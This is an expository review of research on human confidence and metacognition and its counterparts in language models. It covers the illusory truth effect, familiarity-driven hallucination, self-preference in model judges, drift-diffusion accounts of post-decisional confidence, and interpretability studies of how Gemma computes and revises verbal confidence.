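Fazio and colleagues, in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), found that reading false statements made people more inclined to believe them, even when they knew better. Pacific Standard's *The Persuasive Power of Repeated Falsehoods* gives the example of a statement that the short plaid skirt Scots wear is called a sari. People who could name the kilt when asked didn't always use that knowledge, and reading the statement made them more likely to believe it later.

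People are more likely to use what they know if they think about truth from the start. In the studies that Ye and colleagues collected, the effect of repetition on belief was only 0.10 when people had judged whether statements were true on first reading them, compared with 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. When there were signs that particular statements were false, such as a correction or an unreliable source, people on average believed the repeated statements less than new ones.

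### Is it reasonable to believe what is repeated?

*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to argue that believing repeated statements makes people more accurate when their sources are credible but sometimes make mistakes. Suppose a friend checks a claim that is as likely to be true as false, and the friend's checks are right 80% of the time. If the friend says the claim is true, a listener should be 80% sure of it. If the friend checks again independently and gets the same result, the probability rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. But if the friend repeats the claim without checking again, the probability should stay at 80%.

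In the experiments, a computer shows the same sentence twice, and nobody checks it in between. The second reading adds no evidence, but a person who has learned that repeated claims are usually true may treat it as a second check. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment that supports this explanation. The effect of repetition reversed when people had learned to associate ease of processing with falsehood.

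*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* adds that ease can come from a claim's content. A coherent argument is easier to follow, and its coherence is a reason to believe it. But people are better at noticing that something feels easy than why, so they give the same credit to a claim that is easy to read because of the colour of its text.

Ease of processing may not explain the whole effect of repetition. In a competing account, referential theory, reading a statement strengthens the links between its concepts in memory, and people judge truth by how well those links fit together. The effect also occurs when a statement is reworded without changing its meaning, so it can't depend only on recognizing the same words faster. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* used response times to separate several stages of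 the judgement. Repetition made people read faster and biased them towards answering "true", and it may also have made them gather evidence for that answer faster.

Knowing why something feels familiar seems to keep people from being misled in some cases but not others. Macmillan's *False Fame* describes experiments by Jacoby and colleagues in which people read a list of names and, a day later, mistook some of them for the names of famous people. They didn't make this mistake straight after reading the list, when they still remembered that the names came from it. Henderson and colleagues, who tested trivia statements, found the largest effect of repetition straight away, when the repetition should have been most obvious. The difference may lie in what people learned from the first reading. Jacoby and colleagues told people that the names on the list weren't famous, so anyone who remembered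 seeing a name there could tell it wasn't famous, but remembering that a trivia statement appeared ten minutes ago doesn't reveal whether it's true.

### Three meanings of fluency in a language model

Suppose a language model writes an elegant paragraph about a famous scientist but gives the wrong birthplace. The paragraph could be called fluent for three different reasons, and each could lead to a different mistake.

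- The words may have a high token probability, which means that the model finds them easy to predict. The wrong city could be the most probable one because it appears near the scientist's name in many documents.
- The scientist may be a familiar subject. The model recognizes the name, whether or not it has stored the birthplace.
- The wording may be polished. This is a property of the text, and its main effect may be on the person who reads it.

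None of these is the same as a feeling of ease, and no experiment has shown that a language model has one. Retrieval speed, the usual measure of ease in people, doesn't work well for language models. An ordinary model runs through the same layers for every token, so an easy one-word answer takes as much computation as a hard one. The length of a reasoning model's working might be a closer match, but that would need separate testing. Print size has no counterpart in a model that receives only text, because the same word produces the same tokens at any size.

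A language model's verbal confidence appears to reflect more than token log-probability, which might seem the best candidate for the model's equivalent of ease of processing. If verbal confidence only repeated token probability, anything that made an answer more predictable would make the model sound surer. The clearest evidence that language models make a fluency-like mistake concerns familiar subjects.

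### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Familiarity is a useful cue for a language model too. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted how many pretraining documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. As that number rose from about ten to about ten thousand, the accuracy of one large model, BLOOM, rose from 25% to more than 55%. A model that answers only questions about familiar subjects will therefore avoid many mistakes. But it can recognize a person's name without knowing a particular fact about that person.

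In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of recognition inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about players, films, cities and songs, and sorted the names by whether the models gave correct facts about them. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features, to find features active mainly for known names or mainly for unknown ones.

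Steering these features changed the model's answers. When the researchers strengthened the feature for unknown names, the chat version of the model declined to answer questions about people whose names it normally recognized. When they strengthened the feature for known names, it gave made-up facts about people who didn't exist. The features came from the version of the model before chat training, which suggests that pretraining had already produced a way of recognizing names and that later training connected it to refusing.

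In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced more of the process in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball. When asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it replies that it can't identify the person. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. These stay active unless the name is familiar, in which case other features suppress them and the model answers.

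They tested this account by changing the features directly. When they switched on the "known answer" features, the model confidently answered that Michael Batkin played chess, although it had no information about him. These features normally indicate that the model has such information.

The same thing can happen without any interference. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model couldn't supply a correct title, so it guessed. When the researchers weakened the "known answer" features enough, the model apologized and declined to answer.

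This resembles the false fame effect, but Rhodes and Castel cite experiments in people that match it even more closely. In those experiments, making a question's wording more familiar, for example by repeating it, raised people's confidence that they would be able to answer. In both cases, familiarity with something in the question is taken for knowledge of the answer.

The main objection is that a refusal isn't a direct measure of confidence. Steering might have changed the model's tendency to answer without changing its estimate of how likely it is to be right. To test this, researchers could steer the same features while asking the model for that estimate as a percentage. They could also compare its percentages for more and less familiar names, choosing names it answers questions about equally accurately. If familiarity raises confidence, the percentages should be higher for the more familiar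 names.

In the models tested, familiarity with a name makes the model answer instead of abstaining, even when it lacks the fact. This establishes a counterpart to the human pattern in one respect. The researchers found an internal process that produces the behaviour, and steering that process makes the model more or less likely to answer. Imitation of confident writing can't easily explain why changing a name-recognition feature turns a refusal into an invented answer. It is plausible that familiarity also raises stated confidence, but these experiments didn't test that. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may better distinguish a familiar name from a known fact. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

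### Repetition in a prompt

*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) tested the illusory truth effect on 1,000 people and on 1,000 participants simulated by a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Each participant first rated statements on one quality, such as truth, interest or importance, and later rated statements on the same quality or another. Both the people and the model gave higher truth ratings to statements they had already rated for something else. Neither showed the effect when the first rating was also about truth, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that the effect is much weaker in such cases. Repetition didn't raise ratings of interest or importance.

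The model matched the human pattern strikingly closely, which suggests a simpler explanation. The prompts had the model play a participant in a psychology experiment, and its pretraining text probably included many descriptions of such experiments and how people behave in them. It may have reproduced the pattern even if the repeated statements were no easier for it to process.

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that the more often a sentence has appeared in a text, the more likely a model is to write it again, which is one reason models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves. But a sentence can become more probable without the model treating it as true. To connect the two, researchers would have to show that blocking the increase in probability also removes the increase in truth ratings. Until then, a counterpart to the illusory truth effect is plausible, based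 on evidence from one old model.

### Judges that prefer predictable text

Developers often use language models to score answers written by other models. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) found that model judges gave higher scores to summaries with low perplexity than human raters did. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so more predictable text has lower perplexity. An average token log-probability of −0.7, or a probability of about one half per token, gives a perplexity of 2.

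*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) suggests that models tend to favour their own answers because they prefer text that is predictable to them. The researchers had models choose between pairs of answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 favoured its own answers more than people did. They couldn't measure GPT-4's perplexity (how unpredictable a text is to the model), but most of the models they could measure favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, whether or not the judge had written them. A model's own writing is naturally predictable to it, so this preference would lead it to favour its own answers.

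Model judges may also favour text because they recognize it as their own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models trained to be better at recognizing their own writing also favoured it more. Recognition can't explain a preference for predictable text by other writers, but it may add to the preference for a model's own. Predictable text may also have other qualities that judges like, such as a more conventional style or fewer odd phrases. Comparing the judges with people partly accounts for real quality, but people and models may have different tastes. To isolate the effect of predictability, an experiment would have to change how predictable a text is while keeping its content and style the same.

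These judges were scoring the quality of text, usually written by other models, not their confidence in their own answers. The preference would affect confidence if a model judged whether its own answer was correct in the same way, since it would be grading text that it finds unusually easy to predict. This makes it plausible that models use ease as people do, but the evidence is weaker than for familiar names because nobody in these studies changed the signal inside the judge.

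### Readers who trust long answers

The third kind of fluency mainly affects the people who read a model's answers. Rhodes and Castel describe an experiment by Oppenheimer in which a clear font made readers think the writer was more intelligent. A language model almost always writes well, so polish is very weak evidence that a particular answer is correct.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025, Nature Machine Intelligence) compared people's estimates of the chance that an answer was correct with the models' own confidence, taken from token probabilities. People made these estimates after reading answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations written by models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

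Readers who saw the models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. The models' token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than readers did. The researchers then kept the answers the same but varied the length of the explanations and whether they began by saying that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate or help readers tell which ones were right.

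When readers overrate a model's answers, their confidence is out of line with the model's accuracy. A well-calibrated model could still mislead people by explaining every answer at the same length and in the same assured tone, and a badly calibrated one could mislead them less if it wrote briefly. So evidence that people overrate a model's answers isn't evidence that the model overrates them too. Steyvers and Peters suggest that people who know little about a subject may be especially easily swayed by length or by a lack of uncertain language, because they are less able to judge the content itself.

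The readers' mistake can still affect the model, since developers tune models towards answers that people prefer. A model tuned this way may write long, confident answers even when its token probabilities are low. Its style would then become a worse guide to its accuracy, even if its internal information about which answers are right stayed just as good. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that matching the wording of explanations to the model's internal confidence partly corrects the problem without changing the answers. Readers' estimates came closer to the real accuracy, and readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

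## How does confidence change after a decision?

People often notice their own mistakes before anyone points them out. A driver may turn left at a junction and know within a second that they should have turned right. A first-order account can't explain this, but post-decisional evidence might, because it can count against the choice. Signal detection theory doesn't describe how a decision develops over time, so we need a theory that does to explain where this evidence might come from.

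### Evidence builds up to a bound

In the drift-diffusion model, an observer judging whether dots are moving left or right takes many quick, noisy readings of the display and adds them together, which cancels out some of the noise. The running total starts at 0. Readings that favour "right" raise it, and readings that favour "left" lower it. The observer answers "right" when the total reaches an upper bound and "left" when it reaches a lower one. The drift is the average speed at which the total moves towards the correct answer.

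*Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) points out that the model explains why hurrying reduces accuracy. When the bounds are close to 0, decisions are quick, but a run of misleading readings can easily push the total to the wrong bound.

Every decision for "right" ends with the total at the same upper bound. If confidence depended only on the total at that moment, people would be equally confident in all their answers, which they aren't.

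Pleskac and Busemeyer (2007), in *A Dynamic and Stochastic Theory of Choice, Response Time, and Confidence*, proposed a simple solution, which they developed further in 2010. In their two-stage model, evidence keeps building up for a short time after the choice, and people base their confidence on the new total. If the bound is *θ*, the drift is *δ* and the extra time is *τ*, the average evidence for the chosen side is

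*θ* + *τδ* after a correct choice, and *θ* − *τδ* after an error.

Suppose the dots are moving right, the bounds are at +1 and −1, the drift is 0.5 per second and the extra time is one second. If the observer correctly answers "right", the total starts the extra second at +1 and rises to 1.5 on average. If the observer wrongly answers "left", the total starts at −1 and moves to −0.5 on average, so the evidence for "left" falls from 1 to 0.5. Both answers have equal support when they are chosen, but a second later a correct answer has, on average, three times as much support as a wrong one.

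If the noise over one second has a standard deviation of 1, this observer gets 73% of answers right and, if well calibrated, is 73% confident in each when choosing. After the extra second, the total favours the other side in 31% of errors but only 7% of correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the observer would notice 83 of 269 errors and wrongly doubt 49 of 731 correct answers. Switching answers in all these cases would raise accuracy to 76.5%.

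The extra second improves discrimination from an AUROC of 0.5 to 0.76. But average confidence in the original answers stays at 73%, because the rise in confidence for right answers offsets the fall for wrong ones. A well-calibrated person who weighs new evidence fairly won't become surer on average, so fair reconsideration wouldn't explain why people are more confident just after placing a bet.

The model also explains why confidence rises with viewing time in some experiments and falls in others. When the experimenter sets the viewing time, longer looks make people more confident because the total has more time to grow. When people choose when to answer, their slower answers are usually less confident because, in the model, a low drift takes longer to reach the bound and adds less to the total afterward.

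### Noticing a mistake without feedback

Yeung and Summerfield describe experiments by Rabbitt and colleagues, beginning in the 1960s, in which people reliably detected and corrected their own errors without feedback. They were worse at this when the stimulus was very brief or when another stimulus appeared soon after they answered. Both changes would cut short further processing of the first stimulus. Rabbitt compared the process to a committee that announces its decision before all the votes are in.

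*Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring* (Desender, Ridderinkhof and Murphy, 2021) argues that electrodes on the scalp can detect this second stage. A signal called the error positivity usually peaks between 200 and 600 milliseconds after a choice, and it is larger after errors and when people are less confident. It builds up gradually before people report a mistake and is weak or absent when they don't notice one.

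The later evidence can come from sources other than the stimulus. Desender and colleagues list several possible ones, including a fading memory of the display, a sense of conflict between the two answers and the time the decision took. Other people can also provide it, for example by telling a witness that the person they picked is the suspect.

The best evidence that people use what they see after a choice to judge their confidence in it comes from experiments that vary what they see. *Post choice information integration* (2015) reports three such experiments, in which changing how much people could see after choosing changed how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

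More time before answering can improve or worsen people's confidence judgements, depending on what they are judging. In *Metacognitive evaluation of postdecisional perceptual representations*, Balsdon, Wyart and Mamassian (2024) showed people a computer-generated face and asked either which way it was looking or which of its eyes was darker. After every two answers, people said which answer was more likely to be right. When they had to wait 800 milliseconds before answering instead of 100, these confidence judgements improved for gaze but got worse for darkness. Balsdon and colleagues think that people judge their answers from what they retain of the image, and that simple details such as contrast fade sooner than gaze direction. A version with walking figures gave similar results.

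### Changing course in the middle of a reach

Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009), in *Changes of mind in decision-making*, observed people changing their minds in the middle of an action. Three participants watched moving dots and answered by moving a handle to a target on the left or right. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved. On some trials, the hand started towards one target and then curved to the other. Most of these changes corrected an error, and they made all three participants more accurate.

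The participants could see nothing new during the movement, but they hadn't yet used everything they had seen. Signals take time to travel from the eyes to the parts of the brain that make the decision, and a decision takes time to become a movement. Resulaj and colleagues estimated that the last 300 to 400 milliseconds of dots arrived too late to affect the first choice.

They could check this because the dots moved partly at random, so each display favoured one side more at some moments than at others. When people changed their minds, the dots shown just before the hand moved tended to favour the final answer. This makes it unlikely that people were only reconsidering old evidence or correcting a slip of the hand.

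People changed their minds less often than if they had switched whenever the total evidence favoured the other side. In the best-fitting model, the total had to pass zero and reach a separate "change-of-mind" bound beyond it. Resulaj and colleagues suggest that the effort of redirecting the hand may explain this, and a later experiment, *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making*, supports the idea. If so, counting changes of mind will underestimate how many errors people notice.

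van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues (2016), in *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, added confidence to the same kind of task. Four people chose among four targets, which stood for left or right with high or low confidence, so a single movement gave both the answer and the rating. At first, both depended on the same part of the display, and neither used roughly the last 400 milliseconds. People then sometimes changed direction in mid-movement, and more often changed only their confidence. Late dots that supported the first answer tended to raise confidence, and late dots that opposed it tended to lower it.

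Delays like these can make confidence and choice look less connected than they are. Suppose the dots favour "right" until the last 400 milliseconds and then favour "left". A person answers "right" from the early evidence, then gives a low confidence rating based on all the evidence. An experimenter who assumes both reports used the same evidence might conclude that a separate system produces confidence. Van den Berg and colleagues argue that researchers should rule out simple delays before drawing that conclusion.

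This argument applies best to mismatches on single trials. It doesn't explain why people are more confident about strong displays than weak ones when they are equally accurate on both, since both conditions include the delay. For three of the four people, the model also didn't accurately predict how often they would be highly confident when the dots had no overall direction.

### Before and after the choice in the brain

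Goueytes, Stockart and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, looked for the two stages in recordings from electrodes implanted in the brains of 24 people with epilepsy. The patients judged which way dots were moving, answered by moving a mouse to one of two circles, and then rated their confidence from 0 ("sure incorrect") to 100 ("sure correct"). The researchers counted the start of the mouse movement as the moment of decision.

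The researchers looked for places where activity rose after the dots appeared, and rose faster when the decision was quicker, as a running total should. They found this pattern at 41 of the 102 recording sites that responded to the task. The link between activity and decision time was strongest before the decision in the pre-supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, and strongest after it in the insula, a region folded deep inside the brain. Activity after the decision also rose with confidence at 11 of the 41 sites, seven of them in the insula.

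The patients' behaviour also suggested that evidence keeps building up after a decision. The researchers fitted models to 15 patients, and for 13 of them, a model with this continued build-up worked better than one in which it stopped at the decision. On average, the model fitted best when confidence was read 0.3 seconds after the decision.

The dots stayed on the screen until the patients clicked, about a second and a half after the mouse began to move, so these patients had plenty of new evidence. The results therefore don't show how much people can get from signals already on their way through the brain. The main analyses covered only correct answers, so they don't show that the insula detects mistakes. The researchers also didn't stimulate or block either area, so activity there may accompany confidence without producing it.

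### When confidence gets in the way of new evidence

This helps only if people weigh the later evidence fairly. Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, tested whether confident people do so. In three studies with 28, 23 and 25 participants, people judged the direction of moving dots, rated their confidence, saw a second set of dots and then answered again. The second set always moved in the same direction as the first, so it supported the correct answer even when a person's first answer was wrong.

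In some displays, the researchers strengthened the evidence for both directions, which raised confidence without changing accuracy. The effect was small, about 0.2 standard deviations in the first study. But people whose confidence rose more tended to show a larger drop in changes of mind (a correlation of −0.69). This pattern held in all three studies, though a correlation between people can't fully rule out some other difference between them as the cause.

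People can stick with an answer without being biased. A confident person may have had more evidence to begin with, so it would take stronger evidence from the second set of dots to change their answer. In the drift-diffusion model, their running total would start closer to the bound for the first answer. A biased person would also have a different drift, because they would take in evidence faster when it agreed with their first answer. These two explanations predict different patterns of response times.

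Rollwage and colleagues compared ten versions of the model on the second study. In the best version, the first answer and confidence in it affected both the starting point and the drift, with a larger effect on the drift. In the third study, they measured the magnetic fields produced by brain activity while people watched the second set of dots. After confident choices, activity representing the direction of the dots built up readily when the dots confirmed the choice, but hardly at all when they contradicted it.

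To see how much this could matter, suppose the observer in the earlier example takes in later evidence normally after a correct answer, but that after an error the total no longer drifts back towards the truth.

| | Average confidence in the first answer | AUROC | Errors noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the moment of choice | 73% | 0.50 | None |
| One second later, weighing evidence fairly | 73% | 0.76 | 31% |
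| One second later, resisting contrary evidence | 76% | 0.64 | 16% |

The first answers are right 73% of the time in every row. With fair weighing, the extra second improves discrimination and leaves the observer well calibrated. The biased observer still gains some discrimination but becomes overconfident and misses about half of the errors a fair observer would notice.

When people rate their confidence, they sometimes give too much weight to evidence against their answer. Boldt, Sun and Desender (2025) found this in *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making*, which reanalysed nine datasets from 176 people who judged the average colour of eight shapes. This is the opposite of what the positive-evidence account predicts. The evidence came from the shapes people had just judged, whereas Rollwage and colleagues showed new dots after people had committed to an answer.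 Committing may be what makes people favour evidence that agrees with them. Neither result seems general enough to predict how people will treat contrary evidence in a new task.

### Does confidence normally depend on later evidence?

Some researchers doubt that people routinely use evidence that arrives after a choice. Chen and Rahnev (2023), in *Confidence response times*, tested a prediction of several post-decisional models, that people give high confidence ratings faster than low ones. In each of three datasets, with 719 people in total, they grouped people by the rating from 1 to 4 they gave most often. In all 12 groups, the most common rating was also the fastest. Even people who usually chose 1 were quickest to press 1, so the speed of a rating seems to depend more on habit than on how evidence builds up.

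This counts against models in which each rating has its own bound and the bounds for high confidence come first, but not against the original two-stage model, in which the extra time is the same for every rating. In *Flexible Relations Between Confidence and Confidence RTs in Post-Decisional Models of Confidence*, Herregods, Vermeylen and Desender (2024) reply that post-decisional models in general can allow either pattern. They also accept that there is no strong evidence that confidence is computed only after the decision.

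If evidence that arrives after a decision affects confidence, people should judge their answers better when they rate confidence after answering. Korchani and Guggenmos, in *Do confidence computations rely on post-decisional evidence?*, describe a 2025 experiment by Matthews and colleagues that tested this with a motion task and a memory task. People rated their confidence before, while or after answering. The average ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was about the same in all three conditions.

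Korchani and Guggenmos reanalysed the data and found that this ratio was extremely unreliable for individual people, which makes a real difference easier to miss. Someone who has to rate their confidence first can also still choose an answer privately before rating it, so the order of the reports may not match the order of the thinking. In the anagram experiment that Fleming and Daw cite, published as *But I Was So Sure!*, people did better when they rated confidence last, but the second-order model can explain that without any later evidence.

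Other studies show that confidence begins to form before the choice is complete. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, found that neurons in a monkey's parietal cortex carry information about whether a choice is correct shortly before the monkey reports that choice. Green and Rahnev (2025), in *Visual confidence is an online process*, had 25 people continuously mark the direction of moving dots and show their confidence by widening or narrowing an interval around it. Accuracy and confidence both began to rise about half a second after the dots appeared, and confidence started to track accuracy at the same time. This is good evidence that confidence does not form only after a decision. It is less informative about whether later evidence can change confidence, because people in this task never committed to a final answer.

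People's confidence in their errors provides a stronger clue. According to *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, when people report their answer and confidence together, they are often more confident in errors on stronger stimuli than on weaker ones. The pattern reverses when they report confidence afterwards. The two-stage model predicts this reversed pattern because a stronger stimulus provides stronger evidence against a mistake after the decision. If the drift in the example doubles to 1 per second, the average support for a wrong answer after the extra second falls from 0.5 to 0.

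The first pattern probably arises because strong motion speeds up even wrong decisions, and people take a quick decision as a sign that they are right. The original two-stage model can't produce this pattern. *Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models* (Hellmann, Zehetleitner and Rausch, 2024) shows that the model can produce it if confidence depends on the total divided by a power of the time taken to reach it. With the square root of time, for example, a total of 1 counts as 1.41 after half a second but only 0.71 after two seconds. The revised model produces rising confidence in errors mainly when little time passes between the choice and the rating, because less evidence that could reveal the mistake arrives in that time.

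## Do language models evaluate an answer after writing it?

People can revise their confidence after a choice because more evidence reaches them. A language model receives no more outside evidence after it writes an answer, unless it can search or use other tools, but it will still state its confidence if asked. It might work out that rating only at that point, read it from the answer's token probabilities, as a first-order account holds, or retrieve the result of an evaluation it has already made.

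Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*. Their main experiments used the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model, and factual questions from TriviaQA. Gemma first answered each question in a few words. A new prompt then gave it the question, its answer, a line break, and instructions to rate its confidence on ten levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and the model wrote its rating next. Gemma answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71.

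### A signal at the line break

Gemma processes each token through 62 layers, and at each layer a token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. At the line break after the answer, the model has therefore processed the question and the answer but not the request for a rating. If the activations there already contain a confidence signal, and the rating depends on it, the model evaluated its answer before it was asked to rate it.

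The researchers first tested whether they could steer Gemma's confidence ratings. They calculated the difference between its activations at the line break for the 25 answers it was most confident about and the 25 it was least confident about. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference couldn't simply reflect correctness. Adding this difference to the activations for other questions raised Gemma's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was largest at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also changed the ratings, but mainly at layers 30 to 35, which is consistent with a signal that forms at the line break and reaches the colon in later layers. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

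This is evidence against the idea that the model works out its confidence only when asked. But it shows only that a signal placed at the line break can change the rating, not that the model normally puts one there. In a patching test, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other questions, and Gemma's confidence dropped to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break, at a single layer, recovered about 24% of the lost confidence. Restoring those at the next token recovered none. When the researchers left the answer intact and replaced only the line break's activations with an average, this partly disrupted the ratings, so the model does normally use the activations there.

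The line break might still have carried the content of the answer, with the model judging it later. To check, the researchers copied the activations from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating. The high rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt hadn't changed. The opposite swap raised low ratings. Swaps between two questions with similar ratings had less effect, so the change wasn't just the result of inserting activations from another question.

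Finally, the researchers traced how confidence information reaches the rating by blocking attention between tokens. They used a short prompt in which the model rated its confidence from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking it from attending to an irrelevant token. Blocking it from attending to the line break changed up to 21%. Blocking the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect appeared at earlier layers. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon, rather than being computed from scratch at the colon.

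Other tokens may also contribute to the rating. The longer prompt has more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the final colon, and any of them could attend to the answer. When the researchers blocked all later tokens from attending to it, 70% of ratings changed, and 40% still changed when they allowed only the line break to do so. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe retrieval of a stored evaluation as the main mechanism in these settings, but not the only one.

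The prompt also began with a notice that Gemma would see an answer it had given before. This could have led the model to evaluate the answer, so the experiments don't show that a model evaluates every answer it writes in ordinary conversation.

### More than token probabilities

The stored evaluation behind Gemma's verbal confidence contains more than a summary of the answer's token probabilities. Six measures of the answer's log-probabilities, including the average and the lowest, together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's confidence ratings. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering the token just before the answer, whose activations determine the answer's first token, didn't change the ratings.

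The average log-probability, with an AUROC of 0.75, separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the ratings did. Fleming and Daw's second-order model allows for this result, since a separate evaluation can be noisier than the process that produced the answer.

The line break played a similar role in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma when it answered mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions. The researchers also tested Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. Restoring or swapping the activations at the line break changed its ratings, but replacing those activations with an average did not. Information about confidence built up during its written reasoning, so the model could probably draw on that text directly when giving its rating.

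### When the evaluation disagrees with the answer

If a model's evaluation of an answer is partly separate from the process that produced it, the model should sometimes judge its own answer wrong. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, a sequel from the same laboratory, tested this with Gemma on 7,227 TriviaQA questions. Gemma gave a short answer and rated its confidence. In a new prompt, Gemma saw its answer again, said whether that answer was correct, and then gave the answer it believed to be correct. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second.

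Gemma always wrote its most probable token, so chance in sampling can't explain its improvement. But the second answers were typically longer and often contained reasoning, which the first prompt had forbidden. Some of the gain may have come from this reasoning rather than from the earlier evaluation.

Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would reject about 15 of the 755 right ones and 78 of the 245 wrong ones. An answer it rejects is very likely to be wrong. An answer it accepts has an 82% chance of being right, not much higher than the 75.5% for all answers.

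The researchers then looked only at the wrong answers and asked which signals predicted whether Gemma would reject them:

| Signal | AUROC for rejected against accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Token log-probability | 0.48 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.74 |
| Probe on the activations at the line break | 0.96 |

Token probabilities didn't help, which is hard to explain if the same signal produces both the answer and the model's verdict on it. Verbal confidence did better, and the probe did best. The researchers had trained the probe to predict Gemma's verdict, and it could do so from activations that came before the model read the request to check its answer. The verdict was therefore largely settled by then, including when it was wrong. The probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was correct, so the probe's score doesn't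 mean that Gemma recognizes 96% of its mistakes.

A probe at the line break could also predict, to a small extent, whether a correction would work, with an AUROC of 0.61. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time, and Gemma's log-probabilities, verbal confidence and verdict couldn't predict which changes would succeed.

To see whether the signal affects the verdict, the researchers again scrambled the answer. Gemma's d′ for telling its right answers from its wrong ones fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line break's activations raised it to 0.89. Disrupting the line break alone had no effect, but disrupting it along with the answer's last token did more damage at some layers than disrupting the last token alone. The two positions seem to carry overlapping information, so either can partly compensate for the loss of the other.

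Gemma was much better at rejecting wrong answers that another model had made up. On a subset of the questions, it accepted 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of plausible wrong answers from GPT-4o and just 2% of answers from an unrelated subject. This isn't good evidence that it favours its own work. Gemma could answer most of these questions correctly, so it usually had the knowledge to reject GPT-4o's suggestions. Its own wrong answers came from the questions where that knowledge had failed. (A model may also become attached to an answer it can see is its own, but testing that requires experiments that hide or reveal the answer.)

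### A second look without new evidence

Gemma's evaluation resembles the second stage in the two-stage model of human decisions, because both can disagree with the earlier choice. But in the dot experiments, people who changed their minds were still processing motion that hadn't affected their first choice. When Gemma reaches the line break, it has no further information about the question, only its finished answer, which it can now compare with the question.

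The researchers compare this to the difference between recall and recognition. Someone trying to name the capital of Australia might say "Sydney" and then realize, without being told, that it's wrong. They have only the country's name when they come up with an answer, but they have both names when they check it. People can use the same knowledge differently in the two tasks and get different results.

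Rechecking an answer probably can't correct as many kinds of mistake as new evidence can. If an observer misjudges the dots because the first readings were noisy, more readings will tend to reveal the mistake. But if a model learned in training that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will probably use the same false belief to check its answer.

The models tested show a counterpart to second-order evaluation. They can reject their own answers, and the line break contains information that the token probabilities lack. Changing that information changes the rating while the answer stays the same. The researchers also checked simpler explanations. None of the answers contained words such as "maybe", and the vocabulary and length of the questions and answers predicted Gemma's verdicts barely better than chance. There is no support for a counterpart to post-decisional evidence from the world,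 because the models receive no such evidence after answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examines whether confidence also affects when a model abstains.

These results come from open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and mostly from answers of a few words, so they may not hold for much larger models or for long answers, where a mistake can be in any sentence. They also explain little about a model whose ratings hardly vary. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. It also cites work by Miao and Ungar, who found that models use unrelated directions to represent their stated confidence and the information needed to calibrate it. A model could therefore evaluate its answer and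 still not base its rating on the best information it has.

### Does written reasoning improve confidence or inflate it?

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and can then read what it has written. The working adds no outside evidence, but it can bring up facts and contradictions that a quick answer would miss. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that reasoning also changes what a confidence rating is about, from whether the model can solve the problem to whether this particular answer is right.

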